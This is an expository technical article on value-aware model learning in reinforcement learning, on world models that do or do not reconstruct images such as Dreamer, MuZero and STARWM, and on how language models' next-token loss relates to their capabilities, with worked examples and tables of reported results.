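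Nobody knows $V$ before planning, and planning needs the model. The 2017 version therefore minimises the loss for the worst function in a set $\mathcal F$ of possible value functions. Farahmand (2018), in *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning*, notes that Pinsker's inequality limits the worst-case error in expected next value, much as it limits regret, to $\sqrt{2\,KL(p,\hat p)}$ times the largest value that any function in $\mathcal F$ can take. This limit can also be loose. For the swapped car parks, with the driver's values as the only member of $\mathcal F$, the error is 0 and the limit is 15.3. In an extreme example that Farahmand gives, every function in $\mathcal F$ is constant, so no error in the model matters, however large its KL divergence.

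The choice of $\mathcal F$ determines which errors count. If $\mathcal F$ contains every function that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, the worst-case error equals the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement of probability that would turn one forecast into the other. Swapping the car parks moves 60% of the probability by 0.1 kilometres, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.06. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* that this distance stays informative when two distributions don't overlap, whereas KL divergence can be undefined.

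Finding the worst case is hard when neural networks represent the values. Farahmand's iterative version avoids the search by using the value functions that come up during planning:

1. The agent collects transitions $(s_i,a_i,s_i')$ from the environment.
2. It fits the model to its current value function $V_k$ by minimising

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left|V_k(s_i')-\sum_{s'}\hat p(s'\mid s_i,a_i)\,V_k(s')\right|^2.$$

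3. It applies the Bellman update with this model to get $V_{k+1}$.
4. It returns to step 1 with the new value function.

In each round, the model has to be accurate for only one value function. Farahmand proves that, with high probability, the model's squared error in expected next value exceeds the smallest error possible in its class by at most an amount that shrinks as $n^{-1/(1+\alpha)}$, where $n$ is the number of samples and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is larger for richer classes. The smallest error is also measured in expected next value, so it may be zero even if no model in the class can describe the environment. The proof assumes that the model class is convex and that the value function is chosen independently of the data. In practice, agents usually reuse data, which violates the second assumption.

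### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn the same idea into a definition. Take a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal V$ that assign a number to each state. Two models are value equivalent with respect to these sets if their Bellman updates agree:

$$\mathcal T_\pi v=\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi v\quad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi\text{ and }v\in\mathcal V.$$

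The forecast with swapped car parks is value equivalent to the true one for the driver's current values. It would no longer be equivalent if $\mathcal V$ gained a function that gives the car parks different values. In general, as the two sets grow, the set of equivalent models can shrink but never expand.

Maximum likelihood can miss a value-equivalent model even when the class contains one and data are unlimited. Suppose the class contains only the two wrong forecasts in the table. The swapped forecast would lead to perfect planning, but maximum likelihood picks the one with too many jams because its KL divergence is more than 40 times smaller. Grimm and colleagues describe the maximum-likelihood model as a compromise across all policies and all functions, including those the agent will never use. Their own loss adds up the errors that matter to the chosen sets:

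$$\ell_{\Pi,\mathcal V}=\sum_{\pi\in\Pi}\sum_{v\in\mathcal V}\left\|\mathcal T_\pi v-\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi v\right\|.$$

The designer still has to choose $\mathcal V$. If the agent computes values as a weighted sum of fixed features of the state, $\mathcal V$ only needs to contain those features. A model that predicts the rewards and the expected next value of every feature is then as good for that agent as the true model. For agents with neural networks, Grimm and colleagues used a sample of randomly generated networks as $\mathcal V$, which doesn't guarantee that the model will be as good as the true one.

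They compared the two kinds of training on three small tasks: cartpole, moving through four connected rooms, and catching a falling object. An agent gathered data by acting at random, fitted a model, planned with it and then acted in the real environment. In the rooms and catching tasks, they limited the model's capacity by requiring the transition probability matrix to have a low rank, so the predictions for all states had to be combinations of a few shared patterns. When $\mathcal V$ consisted of the value functions of random policies, value-equivalent models did better at every capacity in both of these tasks, and the advantage was largest for the most restricted models. When $\mathcal V$ consisted of functions that the agent could represent, they mostly did better again, including on cartpole with neural networks.

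These tasks are small enough to cover with random actions, and the restriction on the models was severe. Both conditions favour the value-based loss.

### Trouble in continuous control

The loss did much worse on simulated robots. *Decision-Aware Model Learning for Actor-Critic Methods* (Lovatto and colleagues, 2020) combined it with actor-critic methods, which train a policy and a value function together, and found that maximum likelihood often performed better with less computation. *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Modhe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) independently found that existing value-aware losses performed poorly.

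Modhe and colleagues attributed the disadvantage of value-aware training to outdated values. Their agents updated the model many times between updates to the value function, so the model kept fitting values that matched an older version of it. They refitted the value function at intervals during model training and used absolute errors instead of squared ones. With these changes, value-aware training nearly matched maximum likelihood on most of their robot tasks and beat it on some, which is only a weak case for the added complexity.

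Voelcker, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Value Gradient Weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, identified two further problems. First, a value function is reliable only near the states in its training data, but a model can predict states far outside them. If the true next state has a value of 8 and the value network happens to output 8 for some impossible state, the loss doesn't penalize the model for predicting the impossible state. Once the value network changes, that prediction may be badly wrong. Second, the loss has many separate low points, so training can get stuck on such a prediction. In a test with a pendulum and a small neural network, the value-aware model fitted the initial value function by predicting states the pendulum could never reach, and its error grew rapidly after the value function changed. A linear model didn't have this problem.

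Their method, VaGraM, evaluates the value function only at observed states. Near an observed next state $s'$, the value of a predicted state $\hat s$ is approximately

$$V(\hat s)\approx V(s')+\nabla V(s')^\top(\hat s-s'),$$

so the value error is approximately the slope of the value function times the prediction error. Squaring this product isn't enough, because errors in different coordinates can cancel. If value rises by 1 per unit in each of two coordinates, a prediction that is 10 too high in one and 10 too low in the other has no penalty, even though it is far from any observed state. Voelcker and colleagues therefore square the coordinates separately, which up to a constant gives an upper bound:

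$$\sum_i\sum_j\left(\frac{\partial V}{\partial s_j}(s_i')\right)^2\left(\hat s_{ij}-s_{ij}'\right)^2.$$

This is squared error with a separate weight for each coordinate of each observation. Suppose value changes by 3 per metre of a robot's height and by 0.1 per metre of its sideways position. An error of 10 centimetres in height adds 0.09 to the loss, and an error of one metre sideways adds 0.01. With ordinary squared error, the height error would add 0.01 and the sideways error would add 1. The observed next state always minimizes the loss, and is normally the only state that does.

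On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, VaGraM and maximum likelihood did equally well with the usual networks of four layers and 200 neurons per layer. With two layers of 64 neurons, VaGraM kept nearly all of its performance, while the maximum-likelihood agent couldn't keep the robot upright even briefly. Another test added irrelevant numbers, which changed in complicated ways, to the observations. Both methods coped with five of these numbers. With 15, VaGraM earned much more reward. With 20, neither could reliably balance the robot, probably because the value function no longer separated the coordinates that mattered from those that didn't.

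These results fit the capacity argument well. The value-based weights helped when the network was too small or the observations too cluttered, and made no difference otherwise. The weights also depend on the value function already being roughly right.

### MuZero's objective

The best-known use of a value-based objective is in games. MuZero, which DeepMind announced in 2019, learns to play without being given the rules, while its predecessor AlphaZero needed a simulator programmed with them. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026), a study of what can be proved about this kind of learning in linear systems, recounts that MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi. MuZero also beat agents without a model on Atari video games.

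MuZero uses one network to turn an observation into a latent state, a list of numbers whose meaning is learned in training. A second network predicts the next latent state and the reward for each action. A third predicts the value of a latent state and a policy, which gives higher probabilities to moves expected to be better. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that the training targets are rewards, values and the improved policies that search produces. The model therefore does not have to reproduce the board or the screen.

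Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, show that the value part of this objective belongs to the same family as Farahmand's loss. Starting from a real state $x$, let $\hat x^{(m)}$ be the state the model predicts after $m$ steps and $x^{(m)}$ the state the agent actually reached. The loss is

$$\mathbb E\left[\left|\hat V(\hat x^{(m)})-\left(\mathcal T^{\,b}V_{\mathrm{tar}}\right)(x^{(m)})\right|^2\right].$$

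The target $\mathcal T^{\,b}V_{\mathrm{tar}}$ is the sum of $b$ further real rewards and the estimated value of the state reached after them. $V_{\mathrm{tar}}$ is a separate copy of the value network that training treats as fixed. For example, let $m=b=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, and suppose the model's imagined next state has an estimated value of 7. In the real next state, the agent receives a reward of 2 and then reaches a state with an estimated value of 6. The target is $2+0.9\times6=7.4$, and the loss is $(7-7.4)^2=0.16$.

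| Method | Imagined steps $m$ | Real steps in target $b$ | What the loss trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative value-aware learning | 1 or more | 0 | Model |
| MuZero | 1 or more | 1 or more | Model and value function |
| Ordinary value learning, no model | 0 | 1 or more | Value function |

Grimm and colleagues had already described MuZero and several earlier systems in terms of value equivalence, while acknowledging that this leaves out many details. They suggest that MuZero may do better than the others because it trains on many sequences of actions and many functions, including a separate one for each bin in the range of possible values. This suggestion does not cover how well MuZero's model does on policies unlike those in its training.

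### Models that are too certain

The usual form of this loss has a flaw when the model is stochastic, meaning that it gives probabilities for several next states instead of predicting just one. To compute the loss, training draws one imagined state $\hat x$ from the model and compares its value with that of one real next state $x'$. The two draws are independent, so on average

$$\mathbb E\left[(V(\hat x)-V(x'))^2\right]=\left(\mathbb E V(\hat x)-\mathbb E V(x')\right)^2+\operatorname{Var}V(\hat x)+\operatorname{Var}V(x').$$

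Training should reduce the squared difference between the two averages. The variance of the real values is a constant that the model can't affect. The variance of the model's predicted values is the problem, because training can lower it by making the model more certain than it should be.

Suppose the next state is worth 2 with a probability of 60% and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1.2. If the model has the correct probabilities, the imagined and real values differ 48% of the time, with a squared difference of 4, so the average loss is 1.92. A model that always predicts the better state is wrong only 40% of the time, for an average loss of 1.6. Training on this loss therefore favors the second model, which puts the average value at 2. An agent using that model would turn down a certain 1.5 for the gamble and get 0.3 less on average.

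| Model's prediction | Average value | Loss from one draw | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of 2, otherwise 0 | 1.2 | 1.92 | 0.96 |
| Certain of the state worth 2 | 2 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Certain of a state worth 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Drawing repeatedly from the environment at the same state is usually impossible, but drawing repeatedly from a model is easy. The correction by Voelcker and colleagues uses this to estimate the unwanted variance and subtract it. With $k$ imagined states $\hat x_1,\dots,\hat x_k$, whose values average $\hat\mu$, an exact correction is

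$$\left(\hat\mu-V(x')\right)^2-\frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(V(\hat x_i)-\hat\mu\right)^2.$$

The paper puts $1/k$ in front of the sum. That gives the same result for two draws, but for three or more it subtracts too much and would favor models that are too uncertain.

The bottom row of the table shows why MuZero could succeed anyway. Its model is deterministic, so it has no variance to reduce and only has to find one state with the right value. Voelcker and colleagues prove that such a state exists if the state space is connected and the functions involved are continuous. For example, if some states are worth 0 and others 2, some state in between is worth 1.2. The agent will probably never reach that state, but a single Bellman update uses only its value.

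MuZero's loss causes a separate problem if it also trains the value function through a stochastic model. Even with a perfect model, the imagined state may be the one worth 0 when the real one is worth 2. Training then pulls the worse state's estimate towards 2, and in the reverse case it pulls the better state's estimate towards 0. With this loss alone, both estimates would settle at 1.2, and the agent couldn't tell a good outcome from a bad one. Subtracting the variance doesn't fix this, because it corrects only the average. Voelcker and colleagues recommend training the model with the corrected loss and the value function with an ordinary loss on individual states.

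They tested the corrections on 1,000 small random environments, with models too limited to represent the transitions. The corrected loss with $b=0$ reliably gave the most accurate values, ahead of the uncorrected losses and a model fitted by KL divergence, except where transitions were almost deterministic. They then trained agents on three simulated humanoid tasks and four simulated dog tasks, which are among the hardest in a standard collection. Correcting the MuZero-style loss clearly helped on the humanoid tasks but made less difference on the dog tasks. With $b=0$, where the loss trains only the model, the correction made less difference on the humanoid tasks too, and agents did better overall than with the MuZero-style loss.

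Stochastic models did better than deterministic ones on the dog tasks, even though the simulator is deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues think the added noise makes it harder for the agent to exploit errors in the model. On the humanoid tasks, however, a deterministic model with $b=0$ did best.

The iterative loss that had failed for Lovatto and colleagues was stable in these experiments, apparently because the model now worked in a latent space. But on the humanoid tasks, a model trained with this loss achieved almost nothing unless an auxiliary loss also trained it to predict the next latent state. Value alone evidently gave the model too little information to learn from in those tasks.

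### Value-aware models in 2026

Several successors to MuZero include such an auxiliary loss. It gives the model something to learn before the value estimates are informative, for instance when rewards are rare. But it can conflict with the value loss. Suppose the next latent state is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the value of a latent state is its square. A deterministic model trained on the auxiliary loss predicts the average state, 0, which has a value of 0, although the next state always has a value of 1. The two losses are guaranteed to agree only if value is a linear function of the latent state plus a constant.

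TD-MPC2, an agent for continuous control, combines the two losses in this way. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls it a "convergence point" for work on learned models. Other recent methods stay closer to ordinary prediction. *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) keeps a probabilistic model of the next state but matches its training loss to predictions over many steps. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026), which covers agents that learn only from previously recorded data, still uses a maximum-likelihood model as a reference. It compares the value of its own model's next state with the lowest value near the reference model's next state. These two values differ by at most $L_V(\epsilon+\xi)$ if value changes by at most $L_V$ per unit of distance, the two models' predicted states are within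 $\epsilon$ of each other, and "near" means within $\xi$.

Accurate values don't guarantee good plans either. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the same planning procedure with TD-MPC2 and another agent, MR.Q, which had similar errors in their predicted transitions and in the values used for planning. Planning improved TD-MPC2 on nearly every task in a standard collection but consistently made MR.Q worse. One possible reason is that a planner picks the actions with the highest predicted value, so a few large overestimates can do more harm than many underestimates, and an average error doesn't distinguish between them.

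## World models that reconstruct images and those that do not

MuZero and Dreamer both contain a world model, a learned model that predicts how an environment will respond to actions. MuZero's model never has to reproduce the screen. Dreamer, a series of agents whose third version comes from researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, learns mainly by reconstructing images. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) separates models that predict future observations from models that predict only a latent state. Dreamer combines the two approaches, because it plans with latent states but reconstructs images during training.

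### How Dreamer learns

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe that third version, DreamerV3. At each time step $t$, its world model does the following:

1. A sequence model updates a memory $h_t$, using the previous memory, latent state and action.
2. A dynamics predictor forecasts the new latent state from the memory alone, as a distribution $p(z_t\mid h_t)$.
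3. An encoder, which also receives the new image $x_t$, produces a better-informed distribution $q(z_t\mid h_t,x_t)$, and the model draws the latent state $z_t$ from it.
4. From $h_t$ and $z_t$, a decoder reconstructs the image, and two small networks predict the reward $r_t$ and a flag $c_t$ for whether the episode continues.

The prediction loss is the log loss on all three:

$$-\log p(x_t\mid h_t,z_t)-\log p(r_t\mid h_t,z_t)-\log p(c_t\mid h_t,z_t).$$

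Training adds the KL divergence between $q$ and $p$ to the loss. This term pulls the forecast in step 2 towards the encoder's output and, with a tenth of the weight, pulls the encoder towards what the memory can forecast. *Contrastive World Models* (Li, 2026) shows that, apart from the weights, minimising such a loss maximises a lower bound on the log probability of every image and reward. The loss is therefore a full-observation likelihood objective.

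The agent learns its behaviour from imagined sequences of about 15 latent states. One network estimates the future reward from each state and another chooses the actions. Neither uses the decoder, which serves only to influence what the latent states contain.

An image of 64 by 64 pixels in three colours consists of 12,288 numbers, but it comes with only one reward and one continuation flag. The imbalance is far greater when rewards are rare. In the researchers' Minecraft task, an episode lasts up to 36,000 steps and gives a reward of 1 for each of 12 milestones, ending with finding a diamond. Apart from small rewards for gaining or losing health, an episode therefore offers 12 rewards and up to 442 million pixel values.

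Suppose a camera films the road ahead in color at 64 by 64 pixels, and a light that warns of a closed bridge covers 2 by 2 of them. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, getting the light completely wrong adds at most 12 to the squared error. An error of 0.05 in every other value adds about 31, though it would be hard to notice. A model with too little capacity to reproduce both will therefore reproduce the scenery accurately but omit the light.

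### Moving backgrounds

Standard tests tend to hide this problem because their backgrounds don't move. In the DeepMind Control Suite, for example, a simulated body must walk, run or balance something, and can score up to 1,000. Researchers make the test harder by playing videos behind the body.

In *STARWM*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026) did this for six tasks, with the video either playing in order or jumping to a random frame at every step. The table shows their scores averaged over the tasks.

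| Agent | What it reconstructs | Plain background | Video in order | Random frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Whole image | 826 | 165 | 247 |
| R2-Dreamer | Nothing | not reported | 574 | 140 |
| STARWM | Whole image, with the background kept separate | 794 | 437 | 472 |
| STARWM with reward | Same | not reported | 538 | 542 |

DreamerV3 lost 80% of its score when the video played in order and 70% with random frames. R2-Dreamer, which replaces the decoder with a loss that discourages redundant features, did well with ordered video but worse than DreamerV3 with random frames. On the walking task, R2-Dreamer scored 936 with ordered video and 158 with random frames. Agents had three million steps with ordered video and only one million with random frames, which may explain part of that difference. Each task had only three runs, and some results varied enormously.

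In a separate test, the agent's actions changed the colour, size and type of a geometric shape, which appeared at a random position on a random video frame at every step. The researchers then trained classifiers to read these properties from the latent states. With DreamerV3, the classifier identified the type of shape 69% of the time just after an image, but only 29% of the time after 15 imagined steps, when guessing would give 25%. DreamerV3's latent states recorded the position almost exactly, although it was random and useless for prediction. STARWM's latent states discarded nearly all information about position but kept the type of shape, which the classifier identified with over 99% accuracy even after 15 steps.

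This is unusually direct evidence that reconstruction can fill a latent state with irrelevant information. However, the comparison favours STARWM, because the test defines relevant information as whatever the agent's actions control, and STARWM trains on a closely related signal.

### Keeping the background out

One remedy is to give the irrelevant part of the image its own model, as Fu, Yang and colleagues did in *Learning Task Informed Abstractions* (2021). *TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) summarises the method as two world models that reconstruct the image together, while an adversarial loss keeps information about reward out of one of them. The other model captures whatever helps to predict reward, so reward defines what is relevant. The method needs rewards frequent enough to learn from, and a new task may require a different split. It also uses computation to model what the agent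 will ignore.

Splitting the latent state doesn't reliably work. Zhang and colleagues tested two later agents that do this, DenoisedMDP and Iso-Dream++, and both scored lower on average than DreamerV3 with either kind of video. They attribute this to reconstruction, which still pushes the shared encoder to keep everything while the other losses are meant to sort it.

TaskSense filters the image before it reaches the encoder. A small network divides the image into an 8-by-8 grid and uses the previous latent state to set how much of each square passes through. The decoder reconstructs only the filtered image, so hiding the background no longer increases the loss. A penalty on the total amount that passes through pushes the network to hide more.

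With these losses alone, the filter could hide everything, since a blank image is easy to reconstruct. Islam and Huber prevent this with inverse dynamics, predicting the agent's action from the change between two encoded images, since a blank image contains no trace of the action. Relevance here means controllability, because the filter keeps the parts of the image that reveal what the agent did.

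With a random background frame at every step, TaskSense averaged 490 over six tasks and DreamerV3 averaged 397. Neither could do the cartpole or hopper tasks with these backgrounds, so the gain came almost entirely from walking and running. On plain backgrounds, TaskSense averaged 708, below DreamerV3's 777. Islam and Huber describe this as matching DreamerV3 on nearly all tasks, but on the running walker TaskSense scored only 474 to DreamerV3's 724.

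Selecting for controllability also leaves out things that matter but that the agent doesn't directly move. STARWM uses attention to send selected parts of the image to the latent state, while a separate network, not used in planning, reconstructs the rest. The attention is trained with inverse dynamics and a loss that favours content that stays similar from one frame to the next. In a task where a simulated arm has to reach a fixed target, STARWM scored 690 with random video frames in the background but 391 with ordered video, because the ordered video was also consistent over time and displaced the target. Training the attention to predict reward as well raised the second score to 789. In another task, where the agent swings a cup to catch a ball on a string, STARWM scored about 100 with either kind of video. Adding the reward signal raised this to about 300, roughly a third of the 965 that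 DreamerV3 had scored on a plain background.

A person can also point out what matters. Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *Segment to Focus*, use this idea in a related kind of model, which learns from videos that don't record anyone's actions. The model infers a "latent action" that explains the change from one frame to the next. If the background moves too, the latent action ends up describing that as well. In their method, MaskLAM, someone draws a box around the agent in the first frame, and an existing segmentation program follows it through the video. Training then counts only the errors on the agent's pixels:

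$$\frac{1}{\sum_i M_i}\sum_i M_i\left(\hat x_i-x_i\right)^2,$$

where $M_i$ is 1 if pixel $i$ belongs to the agent and 0 otherwise.

On four control tasks with moving backgrounds, a shifting camera and changing colours, policies learned this way earned 36% of an expert's return. Without the mask, the same kind of model earned 8%, and a method that used 128,000 recorded actions earned 57%. The mask helped even without distractions, raising the return from 24% to 49%. Fechner and colleagues suspect that reconstructing even a plain background takes up capacity. In line with this, a latent action of 64 numbers with the mask recovered the true actions as accurately as one of 256 numbers without it.

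MaskLAM still receives the whole image as input. Hiding the background gave about the same accuracy in these tests, but it would also hide a cup that a robot's gripper is about to grasp. The person drawing the box only has to identify the agent, and the model can learn from the data which other objects affect the agent's movements.

### Learning without a decoder

Contrastive prediction removes the decoder altogether. The model has to pick the true future image out of a set of candidates. Li trains Dreamer's latent state $s_t$ this way, together with the next $h$ actions, by minimising

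$$-\log\frac{\exp f(s_t,a_{t:t+h},x_{t+h})}{\sum_b\exp f(s_t,a_{t:t+h},x_b)},$$

where $f$ scores how well a candidate fits and the sum runs over the images in the training batch. In practice, the candidates are encoded patches of images. A detail is relevant if it helps to identify the future, so the model can drop random flicker. A slowly changing background may still be a useful clue, especially if every episode has a different one.

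Li compared this contrastive agent with the original Dreamer on three tasks, with three runs each. The two did about equally well on plain backgrounds. With coloured balls bouncing behind the body, the contrastive agent matched or beat Dreamer on two tasks, and with natural video it did much better on all three. The tasks mainly require the agent to control what is in front of it, and none has a separate target like the one STARWM lost.

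Another option is to predict the next latent state and never compare anything with an image. Yann LeCun proposed joint-embedding predictive architectures on this principle in 2022. An encoder $e$ turns each image into a latent state $z_t=e(x_t)$, and a predictor $g$ minimises an error such as

$$\left\|g(z_t,a_t)-z_{t+1}\right\|^2.$$

In world models that do not reconstruct images, information counts as relevant if the model can predict it. The latent state can omit details such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. In TD-MPC2, the reward and value losses also force the latent state to include what the task requires.

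Latent prediction on its own has a trivial solution. If the encoder gives every image the same latent state, the predictor is always right and the loss is zero. Researchers call this representational collapse. Partial collapse is tempting too, since shrinking all latent states to a tenth of their size cuts the squared error by a factor of 100 without any better understanding of the environment. Reconstruction rules out a constant latent state because no decoder could recover different images from it. Without a decoder, there are several ways to prevent collapse:

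- Contrastive losses penalise it directly. With 50 candidates and a constant encoding, the model can only guess, for a loss of $\ln 50=3.9$ nats. A model that reliably identifies the right image has a loss near zero.
- Some methods compute the target $z_{t+1}$ with a slowly updated copy of the encoder and treat it as fixed. A constant would still give zero loss, but training can't get there by moving the target towards the prediction. In practice this usually prevents collapse.
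- LeWorldModel, a recent joint-embedding model, adds a penalty that makes the latent states follow a bell-shaped distribution. A constant has no spread, so it violates this requirement.
- Reward and value predictions force the latent state to distinguish good situations from bad ones. This gives no protection while all the rewards are zero.

Dreamer also needs a safeguard, because its KL terms are smallest when the latent state carries no information. Hafner and colleagues switch off each term whenever it falls below 1 nat, so that the latent state can carry information about the image.

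A latent state can avoid collapse and still hold the wrong information. Li also tested an agent with a slowly updated target. It performed about as well as the others on plain backgrounds but learned almost nothing on any task when the balls were present. Li suspects that the latent state encoded the motion of the balls, which is easy to predict and satisfies the loss. LeWorldModel hasn't been tested this way, since its published experiments cover four simple environments with stationary backgrounds.

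### The case for reconstruction

The best evidence for reconstruction comes from DreamerV3. Hafner and colleagues trained two altered versions on 14 varied tasks, one in which reconstruction errors could no longer change the latent state and one in which errors in predicting reward and value could not. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction. The researchers report learning curves but no average scores, so the size of the effect is hard to state precisely. An earlier version of the paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), adds that the reward and value signals further improved performance on some of the tasks.

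This counts against the view that a model should learn only what affects reward. The reason is probably that rewards are too sparse to teach an encoder much. If a reward of 1 arrives unpredictably about once in a thousand steps, the rewards from a thousand steps carry only about 11 bits of information in total. Before the first nonzero reward, a model can predict every reward perfectly by ignoring the image and always answering zero. Giving the reward loss more weight doesn't help then, because the error is already zero. Reconstruction teaches the model to tell trees from stone and stone from ore, so it has already learned these distinctions when one of them starts to affect reward.

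Results in Minecraft fit this explanation. Every DreamerV3 run found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, while none of the agents it was compared with found any. Even by the end of training, DreamerV3 found a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes. The agents also differed in many ways besides reconstruction, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of the decoder alone.

The comparison with TD-MPC2 is closer. On 20 control tasks, DreamerV3 did about as well as TD-MPC2 when both received compact measurements such as joint positions, and better when both received images. We would expect this if the decoder mainly helps turn images into a usable state. Hafner and colleagues also found that TD-MPC2's performance from images depended heavily on stacking several frames and training on altered copies of them, which its paper doesn't mention. But with enough data, a model can perform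 well using reward and value signals without reconstruction. After training on 200 million frames of each Atari game, MuZero had a median score of 693% of a human player's, compared with 830% for DreamerV3.

The DreamerV3 experiment removed the dense signal without replacing it, so it doesn't show that the signal has to come from pixels. The first Dreamer paper tried a contrastive loss, which did worse than reconstruction on most tasks. Li's newer version has closed that gap on three of them, with less computation per training step. R2-Dreamer needs less computation still, taking about a quarter of DreamerV3's computing time in Zhang and colleagues' tests with ordered video. Dense training signals clearly help when rewards are rare, but on present evidence a decoder is only one way to provide them, and a poor one when most of the image is moving scenery.

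## Language models and the loss on every token

Language models learn from text much as Dreamer learns from pixels. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers minimize its average log loss over an enormous collection of text:

$$L(\theta)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}-\ln p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

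*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates next-token loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and its loss on the fourth depends on the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The losses on all the tokens add up to the log loss of the whole text, so next-token training maximizes the likelihood of the full observation. Every token has the same weight, whether it answers a question or is one of several synonyms that would fit.

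Developers often report perplexity, which is $e^L$, or log-perplexity, which is $L$ itself. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is about as uncertain, on average, as someone guessing a coin flip. With base-2 logarithms, the total loss is also the number of bits needed to store the text with the model's help (Greene, 2026, *Compression and Intelligence*), so a better predictor can compress the text into fewer bits.

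### One decisive word

Suppose the driver from the earlier examples reads a message, and a model has these losses on it, counting each word as a token:

| Words | Loss in nats |
|---|---|
| The storm passed quickly | 2.0 + 5.0 + 3.0 + 3.5 |
| but the old bridge into town is | 1.5 + 0.7 + 4.0 + 3.0 + 2.5 + 0.8 + 1.0 |
| closed | 0.7 |
| today | 2.3 |

The total loss is 30 nats. The driver needs only the word "closed", which accounts for about 2% of it. The model gave that word a probability of 50%, and raising that to 100% would reduce the loss by 0.7 nats. But the model would reduce the loss just as much by doubling the probability of "quickly" from 3% to 6%, for example by learning that this writer prefers it to "fast".

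Words that settle something a reader will act on are rarer still in most text. If they make up one token in a thousand, raising the model's probability for each correct one from 0.5 to 1 lowers the average loss by only 0.0007 nats.

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found this dilution in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* Ordinary perplexity poorly predicted how well models answered questions about long documents. They then scored only the tokens that became much easier to predict when the model could see the whole document instead of only its last part. The loss on those tokens correlated at −0.96 with benchmark scores.

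### How well average loss tracks ability

The average over all kinds of text is a better guide than this arithmetic suggests. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Pass, 2026) cites Huang and colleagues (2024), who found that models that compress text better also score higher on tests of knowledge and reasoning. A likely reason is that grammar and common phrases are easy to learn, and once a model has learned them, much of any further compression has to come from facts and reasoning.

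The relation isn't fixed, however. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Hong Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained models on simplified data until the loss was as low as it could go. Models trained past that point did better on later tasks, as did larger models, although the loss was the same. Longer training can also do harm. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) report that a small model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse after instruction training than the same model stopped at 2.3 trillion.

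Attempts to forecast task scores from loss have had mixed results. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, predicted a large model's loss on the correct answers to a task, then used that loss to predict its accuracy. Using small models that took 1% as much compute to train, they predicted accuracy to within 2 percentage points on four multiple-choice tasks. But Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found that task performance followed a simple scaling trend in only 39% of the cases they examined.

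OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, thinks average loss is still the best single measure of progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes most AI methods as ways to harness the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The geometric average of the probabilities these models gave to the actual next token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%, a change that looks small for such a large difference in ability.

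Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with counterexamples in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He agrees that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but notes that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes afterward. The table combines figures from Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and from a Chinese report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale.

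| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different data, so only comparisons within a company make sense. o3 scored 22 points more than GPT-4o, though their losses were almost the same, and 12 points more than GPT-4.5, though o3's loss was higher. In Hong Liu and colleagues' experiment, the loss and task scores came from models at the same stage, but here the loss is from before reinforcement learning and the score is from after it. The table therefore shows only that later training can add a great deal of ability, not that equally good predictors of text differ in ability.

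Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, fitted the capability scores of 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, as a linear function of pretraining loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved. The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores, but part of that comes from the release date, so the figure doesn't measure how well loss alone predicts capability. The result hardly changed whether he measured loss on code, web text or other material.

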